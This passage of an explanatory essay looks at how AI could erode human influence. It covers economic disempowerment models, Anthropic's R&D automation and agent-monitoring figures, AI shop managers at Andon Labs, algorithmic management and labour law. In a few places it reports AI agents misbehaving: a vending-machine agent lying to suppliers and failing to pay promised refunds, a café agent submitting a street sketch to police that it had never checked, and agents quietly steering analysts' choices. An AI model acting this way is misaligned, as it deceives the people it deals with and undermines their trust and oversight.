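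Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes and property would preserve people's influence for long, because power in one system can be used to gain power in another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which leads to friendlier laws and attitudes and then to more profit. A state that no longer taxes its citizens' work may also do less to protect them. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), they compare this with the tobacco industry's influence on politics and culture. The comparison offers some hope, since many governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking despite the industry's money, but the industry's opponents included doctors and voters whom the state needed.

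The loss of influence could be relative or absolute. Relative disempowerment means that people stay rich, or get richer, while their share of economic power shrinks. The 25% savers in the table, for example, end up with ten times their old wealth but a thousandth of their old share. Such an economy would be thriving by ordinary measures, but most of its activity might serve AI operations that nobody had much use for, such as building ever larger data centres.

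Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet their basic needs in an economy that is rich overall. If an AI company can earn more by covering a field with solar panels than a farmer can by growing wheat there, the company can outbid the farmer for the land. Enough such purchases would make bread expensive. People whose income had risen tenfold would still be worse off if food, housing and energy cost twenty times as much.

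Some of these claims are better supported than others. Economies depend on human work today, and it follows fairly directly that people would lose bargaining power if AI did that work better and more cheaply, at least if they own little besides their labor. The further claims, that every system would drift the same way and that people could not reverse it, are conjecture, and the paper gives no probability or timetable.

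### Handing over to aligned AI

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, objects that handing decisions over to aligned AI may be a good thing. Many people let a fund manager invest their pension and are better off for it. Similarly, if an AI system understood what a town's residents wanted from their buses and planned the routes better than the council could, the residents would get more of what they wanted by letting it decide. An account that counted every such case as disempowerment would treat these improvements as steps towards catastrophe.

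This is a serious problem for the idea of relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends. But if aligned AI systems did this for people, it isn't obvious what people would have lost. They might still value making the choice themselves, as the residents who wanted to vote on closing their high street did, but losing that would be much less serious than the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe.

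Kulveit and colleagues are more convincing when they question whether the AI would be aligned with people in general. A bus company's AI, like the hospital's, could do exactly what its owner asked and cut every route that lost money. They also doubt that close supervision could solve this problem, because AI systems would do too much work, too fast, for people to follow.

A good handover and a bad one might also look alike at first. In both, the buses run well and the council stops employing anybody who can plan a route. The difference shows only when residents want something the system doesn't provide. They have delegated the decision if they can still overrule the system, change supplier or plan the routes themselves. Otherwise they have given it away, and they will be all right only as long as the AI's aims happen to suit them. Davidson's point is therefore a stronger argument for reversible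 delegation than for irreversible delegation, unless people are very sure of the AI.

It would help to know how much decision-making companies and governments have already handed over to AI. EconoTimes reports that Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output and its role in major corporate decisions, laws and cultural works. They do not say what level should cause alarm. Nobody has such figures for most of the economy, but one AI company has started to publish similar figures about itself.

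### How far one AI company has gone

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated how much of its own research and development its AI model Claude was doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figures as a way for outsiders to see how far AI is building its own successors. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) that Claude led 26% of the work in August and collaborated with people on more than 90%. It was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

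IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the scale, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. It runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works without people. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude led under 1% of the work in February, so most of the change took place within six months.

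Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and documents and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. This method gives some reason for caution, because if Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the error could affect both the investigation and the ratings.

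Outsiders have only partly checked the broader picture. In November the evaluator METR, which had unusually good access to Anthropic, concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, though less than if it came from Anthropic alone.

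Leading a task differs from deciding what the task should be. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the stages of delegation to a career. A new employee fixes a button that doesn't work. A more experienced one finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and chooses the method. The most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. In a separate analysis of sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

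In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Together they made more than a billion decisions that month, too many for staff to approve, so an automated system screens each decision before it takes effect. It blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work. According to IT之家, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to a person. Engineers may also review what their own agents produce. Even so, nearly all of these small decisions take effect without a person's approval, and machines now do most of the checking too.

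An AI company is probably far ahead of the rest of the economy in using AI. Its staff know the tools better than anyone, and much of their work is programming, where a test can often show whether the result is right. The figures are also a better measure of how much work AI does than of who has authority over it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests also tracking things such as how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes on equipment instead of people, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions.

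### Decisions that people think they made

Surveys of who decides what could also miss transfers of decisions that the people involved don't notice. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin behind that article, tested this assumption with 50 professional analysts. Each used an AI agent to analyse data on a policy and then recommended whether to extend or end it.

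The task included four choices of method, each with two defensible answers. For each choice, the analyst's agent was randomly assigned an answer to favour and made the best honest case for it. The analysts, who did not know that the agent's preference was random, chose its answer 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had ignored it. The agent's view also raised the rate at which analysts abandoned an answer they had already favoured by 53 percentage points.

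The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could have been chance. But somebody who knew only which methods the coin flips had favoured could have predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common one. So the agents seem to have influenced the conclusion mainly through earlier, more technical decisions.

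More than half of the analysts felt the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A manager who read their reports would have thought people had made the decisions.

The result differs greatly from the medical and other datasets in which people too often rejected good advice from AI. One possible reason is that the analysts' agents were doing the work as well as giving advice, so accepting a suggestion was the easiest way to continue. Another is that neither answer was wrong, so the analysts had little reason to reject a reasonable suggestion. They might have resisted more if the agent had argued for something foolish. The trial had only 50 participants and one kind of task, so it doesn't show how common this is elsewhere.

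The agents in the trial had different preferences, assigned by coin flip. Outside the trial, copies of one model would probably have similar preferences, so analysts who deferred to them could all agree, but their agreement wouldn't be independent evidence that they were right. The town councils that ask one model about flood risk are in a similar position.

### Ordinary companies

Armstrong and Shah studied more ordinary workplaces. Their MIT working group interviewed managers, developers and workers at more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, and published the results in April 2026. Wherever these companies used generative AI, people moved from doing a task to supervising it. Some customer service staff, for example, now watch over a chatbot's conversations instead of talking to customers themselves. Armstrong and Shah compare these staff to machinists,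 who used to guide a milling machine by hand and now oversee one that follows a program.

Some uses of AI also reduce the number of people who have a say. An employee preparing a document may need the views of experts in several departments. Companies have tried using AI to predict what those experts would say, based on their past writing. The experts keep their authority, but an employee who is satisfied with the prediction has no reason to ask them, so the experts lose the chance to say that they have changed their minds.

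But the study doesn't fit the view that competition dictates every step. The companies differed widely in where they used AI and how much they left to it, and workers often had considerable freedom in how they used the tools. The most mature projects often depended on support and criticism from the experts closest to the work. Critch, like Kulveit and colleagues, could answer that competition hasn't had time to drive out firms that adopt AI slowly. The tools were often unreliable during the three years of experiments, so a company that held back may have lost very little. If more capable agents make holding back a large disadvantage, companies' choices should become more alike, and repeating the study could show whether they have.

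People who supervise a machine can also lose the ability to take decisions back from it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who use AI agents for a long time lose the skills they need to oversee them. They want designers to treat the supervisor's needs as equal in importance to the agent's abilities. Their position paper draws on earlier research about automation and doesn't measure the decline in users of AI agents. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent change in how much skill jobs required, but a job can still require a skill long after the person doing it has stopped practising it. A company might learn what its supervisors can still do only when it needs them to work without the machine.

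## What it is like to work under a machine manager

Unlike the customer service staff in Armstrong and Shah's study, who supervise a machine, many workers have software supervising them. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers. If most people worked inside a global management system, they would deal with this part of it every day.

Firms already commonly use software to manage workers. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), an OECD study, surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries, but not the workers they managed. Among the American firms, 90% used at least one tool of this kind, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures make the software sound more powerful than it is, because a firm that only draws up its rota by computer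 counts the same as one that tracks every minute. Nearly two-thirds of the managers had at least one worry about the tools, such as not knowing who was accountable for a wrong decision or not being able to follow the software's logic.

### Six parts of a manager's job

Management is a bundle of different jobs, and software has gone much further in some of them than in others.

| Function | What software does now | What a person usually still does |
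|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Screens and ranks applications; in a few trials, interviews people and offers them jobs | Interviews the shortlist and makes the offer |
| Assigning | Offers drivers their trips, sends warehouse staff to the next shelf, draws up rotas | Deals with absences, quarrels and anything the software can't see |
| Monitoring | Records location, speed, pauses and calls | Decides whether there was a good reason for a pause |
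| Rating | Turns output figures and customers' scores into a ranking | Writes appraisals and hears complaints |
| Paying | Sets the fare for each trip, works out bonuses | Sets salaries and the total budget |
| Dismissing | Flags poor scores, issues warnings, suspends accounts on some platforms | Approves the dismissal and tells the worker |

Human managers can have very little part in a dismissal. The Conversation recounts how Ibrahim Diallo lost his job because a former manager had not renewed his contract on a new computer system. Other automated systems then carried out the dismissal, which his current managers could neither explain nor overrule. These systems were a badly designed chain of ordinary programs and involved no AI. Amazon automated dismissals deliberately. Its warehouse software generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors, although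 they could override it, according to a letter from the company's lawyer published in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019). Amazon dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore site in roughly a year.

Applicants may never learn that software turned them down. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in a University of Miami law journal, describes a man over forty who applied for more than a hundred jobs through systems run by the company Workday and got none. He sued, alleging that the screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The court let the claim go forward as a nationwide collective action without deciding whether he was right. In July 2026, Fortune published a report that 26 Meta employees had accused the company of using AI to target people on medical, parental or family leave for layoffs.

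Managers also consult chatbots about their staff informally. Fortune (2025) reported that far more American companies had talked about giving managers coherent training and guidelines for this than had done so. In companies without them, the table's last column depends on each manager's habits, and a worker would have no way of knowing how much of her appraisal came from a chatbot.

### Warehouses and platforms

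Electronic monitoring seems to make work slightly worse on average. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) pooled 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the correlation with job satisfaction was −0.10. Both are small, and monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between workers. But the correlation with performance was almost zero, so employers did not seem to gain much from it.

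An average like this covers everything from a call centre that records conversations to a warehouse that counts seconds. How employers use the data probably matters more than whether they collect it. In December 2024, the staff of a US Senate committee reported in *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries in 2023 than the industry average. They blamed the pace of work and cited internal company studies linking speed to injury. Amazon rejected the report's conclusions. A human manager could set the same pace, but would have trouble checking it for every worker every minute.

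The evidence on autonomy is mixed. For *Good Gig, Bad Gig*, Wood, Graham and colleagues (2019) interviewed 107 and surveyed 679 online freelancers in South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, who did work such as translation and data entry. The platforms controlled them mainly through ratings given after each job, so workers could often choose when, where and how to work, and many valued this. But they needed good ratings to get the next job, and some worked through the night to meet a deadline on the other side of the world. The cleaning firm in Heylighen's example has much the same freedom.

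Software can also change what a worker earns from one job to the next. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. After Uber began to set each fare and each driver's pay separately in 2023, the company's typical share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and drivers found it harder to predict what they would earn. The drivers volunteered their records, so they may not be typical. Uber's system is a small version of the individual pricing Parson feared from Max.

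### The shop in San Francisco

In these warehouses and apps, people write the rules and the software applies them. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents with real money, has tried something closer to a machine boss. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that the rent is $7,500 a month. Andon Labs then gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card, internet access and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

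*The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the AI agent managing Andon Market, chose the shop's name, stock, prices and opening hours and commissioned a mural. The shop opened in April 2026 and sold books, candles, prints and games. Luna watched the shop through security cameras and dealt with people by email and telephone.

Luna also hired the staff. It advertised on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants with its camera off, Moneywise reports. Felix Johnson, one of the first two people it hired, told NBC News that he had been wary because the site has many AI scams. The interview left him impressed and "a little jarred". Luna also handled shifts and pay negotiations, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

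Andon Labs kept some powers for itself. It was the workers' legal employer and guaranteed their pay so that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", according to a company statement quoted in Fortune (2026). Its staff approved large purchases. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* explains that they otherwise planned to step in only if Luna did something illegal or unethical.

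### Seventeen late shifts

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss one of its workers, the first time, to the company's knowledge, that an AI boss had done so. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that under the staff handbook, which Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.

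Luna did not apply the rule, because the handbook was no longer in the text it was working from. TechFeed's summary of a report by The Decoder adds that Luna logged only 6 of the 17 late arrivals. On one of those days, the worker was alone on shift and opened the shop 68 minutes late. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes how Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the worker went anyway. Another time, Luna told the worker to "STOP" because nobody else was minding the shop.

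Eventually a member of Andon Labs' staff asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the worker was the right fit, but Luna proposed only a formal warning. According to Nasha Niva's *AI Network First Self-Fires a Person*, which relays a report in TIME, the staff member replied that people had already spoken to the worker several times and asked again about the worker's suitability. Luna then recommended dismissal. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, admitted that the question was leading. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had suggested that a person break the news in a conversation.

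So it overstates the case to say that a machine fired somebody. The employer had more or less made up its mind, and its software agreed after a second hint. Stan also writes that Luna had been issuing warnings and arranging extra training for months. If so, it is odd that Luna proposed starting with a formal warning. Perhaps the earlier warnings were informal, or Luna had lost track of them too.

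Andon Labs later replayed the situation with other companies' models. The most advanced ones made the same decision, while weaker ones hesitated more. Petersson worries that developers are training models to be "more ruthless" in pursuing goals. The replays are consistent with that worry, but better models may simply be quicker to infer what their employer wants. Luna was more careless than ruthless. According to Barmann, it was too quick to recommend a replacement who seemed underqualified and had already missed an interview.

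Workers' opinions of Luna differ widely. One told Pirate Wires it was "the easiest job I've ever had", under a manager who was barely there. Nasha Niva reports that one worker said the arrangement made him sick, but that he needed the job. In an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a clerk named Carson called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. He sometimes ignored its instructions to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept asking him to remove an electrical cover that was fixed in place, because it had mistaken the cover for a loose coaster in photographs.

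Some workers liked the easy atmosphere, but Luna was lenient partly because of a memory fault that developers are trying to fix. A version that kept its handbook in memory would have logged all 17 late arrivals and could have acted after the third.

The shop has not made a profit. Its balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 in five months, according to Ynetnews, and was about $60,000 by September. Revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Petersson partly blames Luna's leniency, but one unpunctual worker can hardly have cost nearly $39,000. If the five months' rent of $37,500 came out of Luna's budget, it would explain almost the whole loss, and the main problem was that the shop sold too little to cover it. When an SFGate reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon, there were no other customers. He had to buy his root beer from Luna by telephone, although the clerk at the counter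 could have sold it to him.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' second shop, a café in Stockholm, opened in mid-April 2026, managed by an AI agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), an AP report, describes how Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona also advertised for baristas and, according to Fortune, screened applicants, interviewed them by telephone and made the offers. By early May the café had taken over $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 was left of its budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-off costs.

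Mona was weak at ordering supplies, and bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café. Some days it ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The company says the model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, and when earlier orders fall outside that text, the agent has no record of them. A stock list that Mona had to consult before each order might have prevented much of this, so the problem is partly in how Andon Labs set up the agent.

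Forgetting doesn't explain all of an AI manager's mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which its AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. The staff, who could see and handle things in the café, were correcting Mona's mistakes all day without a manager's authority or pay.

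Scheduling was poor in both cities. SFist (2026) reports that Luna got the San Francisco shop ready for its opening day but scheduled nobody to work. Mona, which runs day and night, often messaged baristas outside working hours, a practice frowned on in Sweden.

The evidence on honesty comes mostly from an earlier trial, in which Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a vending machine business. According to AP, that agent promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better deals. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* describes how *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated a similar machine into giving away its whole stock. In Stockholm, Mona sent the police a sketch of the outdoor seating although it had never seen the street, and the police returned the sketch for revision. A worker whose boss behaved like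 this would have reason to get every promise about pay or holidays in writing.

Willison objects that the police and the suppliers never agreed to take part. When Mona made a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" that somebody had to read. He wants a person to approve any message that affects outsiders. This would protect the suppliers, but that person would also take over much of the manager's job.

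Two small shops can't show whether machine managers are better or worse than human ones, because nobody ran matching shops under people. They also can't show how workers would fare if an AI manager controlled their income, because Andon Labs guaranteed it. The novelty attracts some of the customers and may make the staff more patient. Andon Labs also has a commercial interest, because both the failures and the successes publicize Pion, an agent that it released as a research preview in September and says can run any company autonomously. The trials do show that a current AI agent can hire people, give them work and begin to dismiss them, even while it forgets its own rules.

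### Arguing with a bot

Carson, the clerk in San Francisco, sometimes ignored Luna's instructions. But on Wikipedia, a bot called ClueBot judges contributors' edits and immediately undoes those it identifies as vandalism. *When Bots Evaluate Humans*, published in the journal *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026, examined how ClueBot got the authority to overrule contributors. The paper analysed several weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders as they decided whether to approve the bot. At the time, it was catching about 70% of the edits that people had identified as vandalism, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026).

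Contributors objected to the bot's decisions, so the developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge it. Jason Thatcher, one of the researchers, calls this a "bot-human-bot negotiation". The documentation of the current version, ClueBot NG, shows part of what there was to negotiate. If the bot is allowed to wrongly flag one good edit in 400 as vandalism, it catches about 55% of actual vandalism. If the limit is one in 1,000, it catches only about 40%. Technical facts alone can't settle which limit is better, because that depends on how much an innocent contributor's annoyance matters compared with a vandalised article. Wikipedia's editors chose the stricter limit.

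This case is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good. The debate was public, the developers were volunteers who needed the community's approval, and a contributor who felt insulted could leave without losing any income. The study covers only one bot on one website, and a warehouse worker probably could not negotiate her scanner's rules in the same way. A union might be able to do so for her if it could see the rules.

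### Manna

The best-known long-run story about machine managers is *Manna*, a novella that Marshall Brain, the founder of HowStuffWorks, published online in 2003. It begins in a burger restaurant in North Carolina, where a program called Manna keeps track of customers and chores and speaks to each worker through a headset. It tells a worker to walk to the store cupboard, take out the mop, and clean the floor, and he confirms each step before it gives him the next. The system needs no robots because the workers supply the eyes and hands. The toilets are spotless, customers are happy, and the owner can do without experienced managers.

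Other chains buy the software, and the copies exchange records about their workers. If a worker argues with one copy of Manna, soon no other copy will hire him. These shared records matter more to the story than the headsets. A bad human boss is bearable partly because a worker can leave for another who doesn't know what the first thought of him.

Brain then describes two outcomes. In the United States, robots learn to see well enough to replace the workers too. The owners keep the gains, and the government houses the unemployed in huge, cheap dormitories run by machines. The residents can't really leave. In Australia, a project sells shares in a new society, and each citizen owns an equal part of its robots and resources. Everyone gets the same weekly allowance of credits, and nobody has to work. The narrator gets out of the dormitories because his father had bought him a place in the Australian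 project.

The technology is much the same in both countries, so Brain attributes the difference to ownership. He may overstate its importance. The good society also watches everybody, and its citizens have implants that can cut off a person's control of her own body if she is about to commit a crime. Shared ownership gives them an income, but their protection from misuse of the implants depends on the rules being fair and staying fair, which Brain mostly takes for granted.

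Parts of the first chapters have come true. Many warehouses use headsets that direct workers from shelf to shelf, and Amazon's software has timed pauses. Andon Market is almost the reverse of the burger restaurant, with a forgetful manager whom the staff can ignore. But what separates Luna from Manna is mainly memory, eyesight and the power to enforce an instruction, and none of these would make a manager kinder. Working under Manna is also only a stage in the story. Once robots are cheaper, people and machines stop managing anything together, as in Critch's production web. (Whether enough paid work would be left is a separate matter.)

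### What the law requires

Nobody in the burger restaurant can appeal to a person, a situation that European law now tries to prevent. Since 2018, the EU's data protection regulation has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to serious decisions that software makes alone. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied it to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

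The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account or end the contract. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use and give written reasons for decisions like these. A worker can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or use data to predict whether they will organise. They must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. Workers are presumed to be employees when the facts indicate that the platform controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise.

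Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so there is hardly any evidence yet of how it works. In a country that missed the deadline, drivers have to rely mainly on the older rules. The directive also covers only platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, so it doesn't apply to Mona's baristas in Stockholm, who have a machine as their manager but work for an ordinary employer.

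A rule requiring a human decision is also easy to satisfy on paper. A manager who has to approve fifty suspensions in a morning could easily defer to the software, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did to their agents. The Amsterdam judgment is helpful here because the court looked at what the reviewer actually did. The rule would face the opposite problem in Andon Labs' case, where people made the decision but could present it as the machine's.

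American workers have less protection, because most private employers can dismiss them for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory. According to Fortune (2025), Colorado was the first state to pass a law on AI at work, with annual impact assessments and rules on fairness. Its lawmakers then postponed it. California's legislature passed a "No Robo Bosses" bill that would have required human oversight of promotions, discipline and dismissals, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 as too broad. Two other Californian measures are in force, though neither requires a person to decide whether a worker is dismissed. Regulations that took effect in October 2025 confirm that the state's discrimination law covers automated hiring and firing. A law in force since 2022 makes large warehouses tell workers their quotas and bans quotas that leave no time for meal breaks or the toilet.

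## What work and income would be left for people

Laws on quotas, meal breaks and dismissal protect only people who have jobs. The assumption that most people would work inside a global management system could be wrong if employers no longer needed most people, or if they hired them but paid too little to live on.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. A hospital's purchasing officer checks stock, compares quotes, haggles with suppliers and hears from nurses about gloves that tear. Suppose software takes over the stock checks and the quotes, which used to fill half her week. She can now handle twice as many orders, which makes each hour of her work more valuable. But if the hospital doesn't want to buy more, it needs half as many purchasing officers, and those who stay may have to compete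 with former colleagues who would do the job for less.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks jobs down much further, into elementary tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and noticing when students look lost. At this level of detail, a new job is only a new combination of old tasks. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI models, decides what she wants, writes it down, reads the result and tries again. If machines could do all the elementary tasks, they could also do jobs that nobody has invented yet, and it would be little comfort that earlier technologies created new jobs.

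So far, at least in software, the tasks left to people limit the gains from AI. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that the number of code changes these developers saved rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% with interactive assistants and by 180% with autonomous agents. But MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* adds that they started only 50% more projects and released 30% more software, and that downloads did not rise to match. The economists attribute this gap to the steps that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They also expect AI to get better at those steps, so the people who do them may not remain in demand.

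### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh ask what happens to wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to do every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot, although people find it easy. At any time, machines can do every task that needs up to a certain amount of computing, and only people can do the rest.

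Let Φ (phi) be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of work that all existing machines can do, L the amount that people can do, and A the general level of technology. Korinek and Suh assume that plenty of one task cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. With the value they use for this in their simulations, output is

Y = A ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L].

This holds until Φ reaches K/(K + L). After that, people are no longer scarcer than machines. Some of them do the same tasks as machines, and they earn only what a machine would earn for the same work.

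Suppose that machines can do ten times as much work as people. If output and wages both start at 1 when machines do nothing, the formula gives these results:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

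Wages rise at first because people can concentrate on the tasks machines can't do, which cheap machine work makes more valuable. Wages peak when machines can do about 70% of tasks. Past that point, people crowd into the shrinking set of remaining tasks, and wages fall even though output is still growing.

The table keeps the number of machines fixed. If investment had increased it tenfold by the time machines could do 90% of tasks, the wage would be about 30 instead of 1.2, because people would be scarce in a much larger economy. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment adds machines compared with how fast automation spreads to new tasks. But once machines can do every task, the wage drops to 1 however many machines there are.

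If some tasks always remain for people, wages depend on how fast machines take over tasks, as Korinek and Suh stress in a later abstract. With the values in their simulations, wages grow in the long run at twice the rate at which machines take over the remaining tasks, as long as that rate is below 9% a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but more slowly than output. Above 18%, they fall to the machine's level and stay there. These thresholds are illustrations, since the model's economy can grow by 18% a year, far faster than any rich country has sustained.

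Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Everything, within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| AGI in five years | Everything, within five years | Collapse after about three years |
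| Burst of automation | Many tasks within a few years, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year |

If a burst of automation made wages collapse, that would not prove that human work was finished, because later investment could make workers scarce again. But someone who lost their livelihood at 50 might not see the recovery.

Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. Land and minerals are in fixed supply, and if they account for a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. After 25 years, human work is no longer scarcer than machine work. AI that did scientific research could raise productivity, A, and with it the wage that people earn when machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two effects in one model, so they do not establish which would be larger.

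The effects could also depend on workers' skills. If machines keep taking on more tasks but never do all of them, a shrinking group of the most skilled workers could earn more and more while everyone else's wages fell to the cost of using a machine instead. The most highly trained workers would lose the most when machines caught up with them.

### Pascual Restrepo's compute economy

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, skips the race and works out where it would end. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work for some finite amount of computing, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is then

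X = L + Q/α,

where L is the number of hours people spend on it, Q the compute used for it and α the compute needed to replace one human hour.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand or become ever more expensive if the economy is to keep growing. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics. He proves that AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

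An employer compares a worker's wage with the cost of the compute that could replace her. If that compute costs $40 for each hour of an accountant's work, the employer has no reason to pay her much more than $40 an hour. If the cost falls to $4, her wage for that work cannot stay far above $4 unless buyers want a person. If some clients will pay $16 an hour extra for a human accountant, she can earn $20, but only for as many hours as those clients will buy. She could also switch to a task that requires more compute to replace. If that compute cost $15 an hour, $15 would be her new limit. In Restrepo's model, people end up doing whichever of their tasks would take the most compute to replace.

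The same comparison keeps her employable, because an employer with a $4 alternative would rather hire her at $3. But the limit also applies to supplementary work that AI never takes over, because employers would buy the compute that could replace the people doing it if that compute cost less than their wages.

When all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A × (compute + the compute it would take to replace everyone's work),

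where A is now the output from one unit of compute. The labour share is the human part of the bracket divided by the whole bracket. If AI compute can do as much as people, the labour share is 50%. If it can do 99 times as much, the labour share is 1%. As compute grows, the share approaches zero, although wages do not.

This limit could be a long way off. Restrepo uses estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations a second in 2023 and that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18. At those rates, eight billion brains could do at least 80,000 times as much computing as all the computers. The comparison is very rough, because AI may need much less computing than a brain for the same task.

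Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because some workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This need not contradict the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh, because he compares against an economy with no compute at all. In the table calculated from Korinek and Suh's formula, the wage is the same with full automation as with none, and both are far below the peak. People whose work is valuable today partly because machines do the rest could therefore lose a great deal even if his proof holds.

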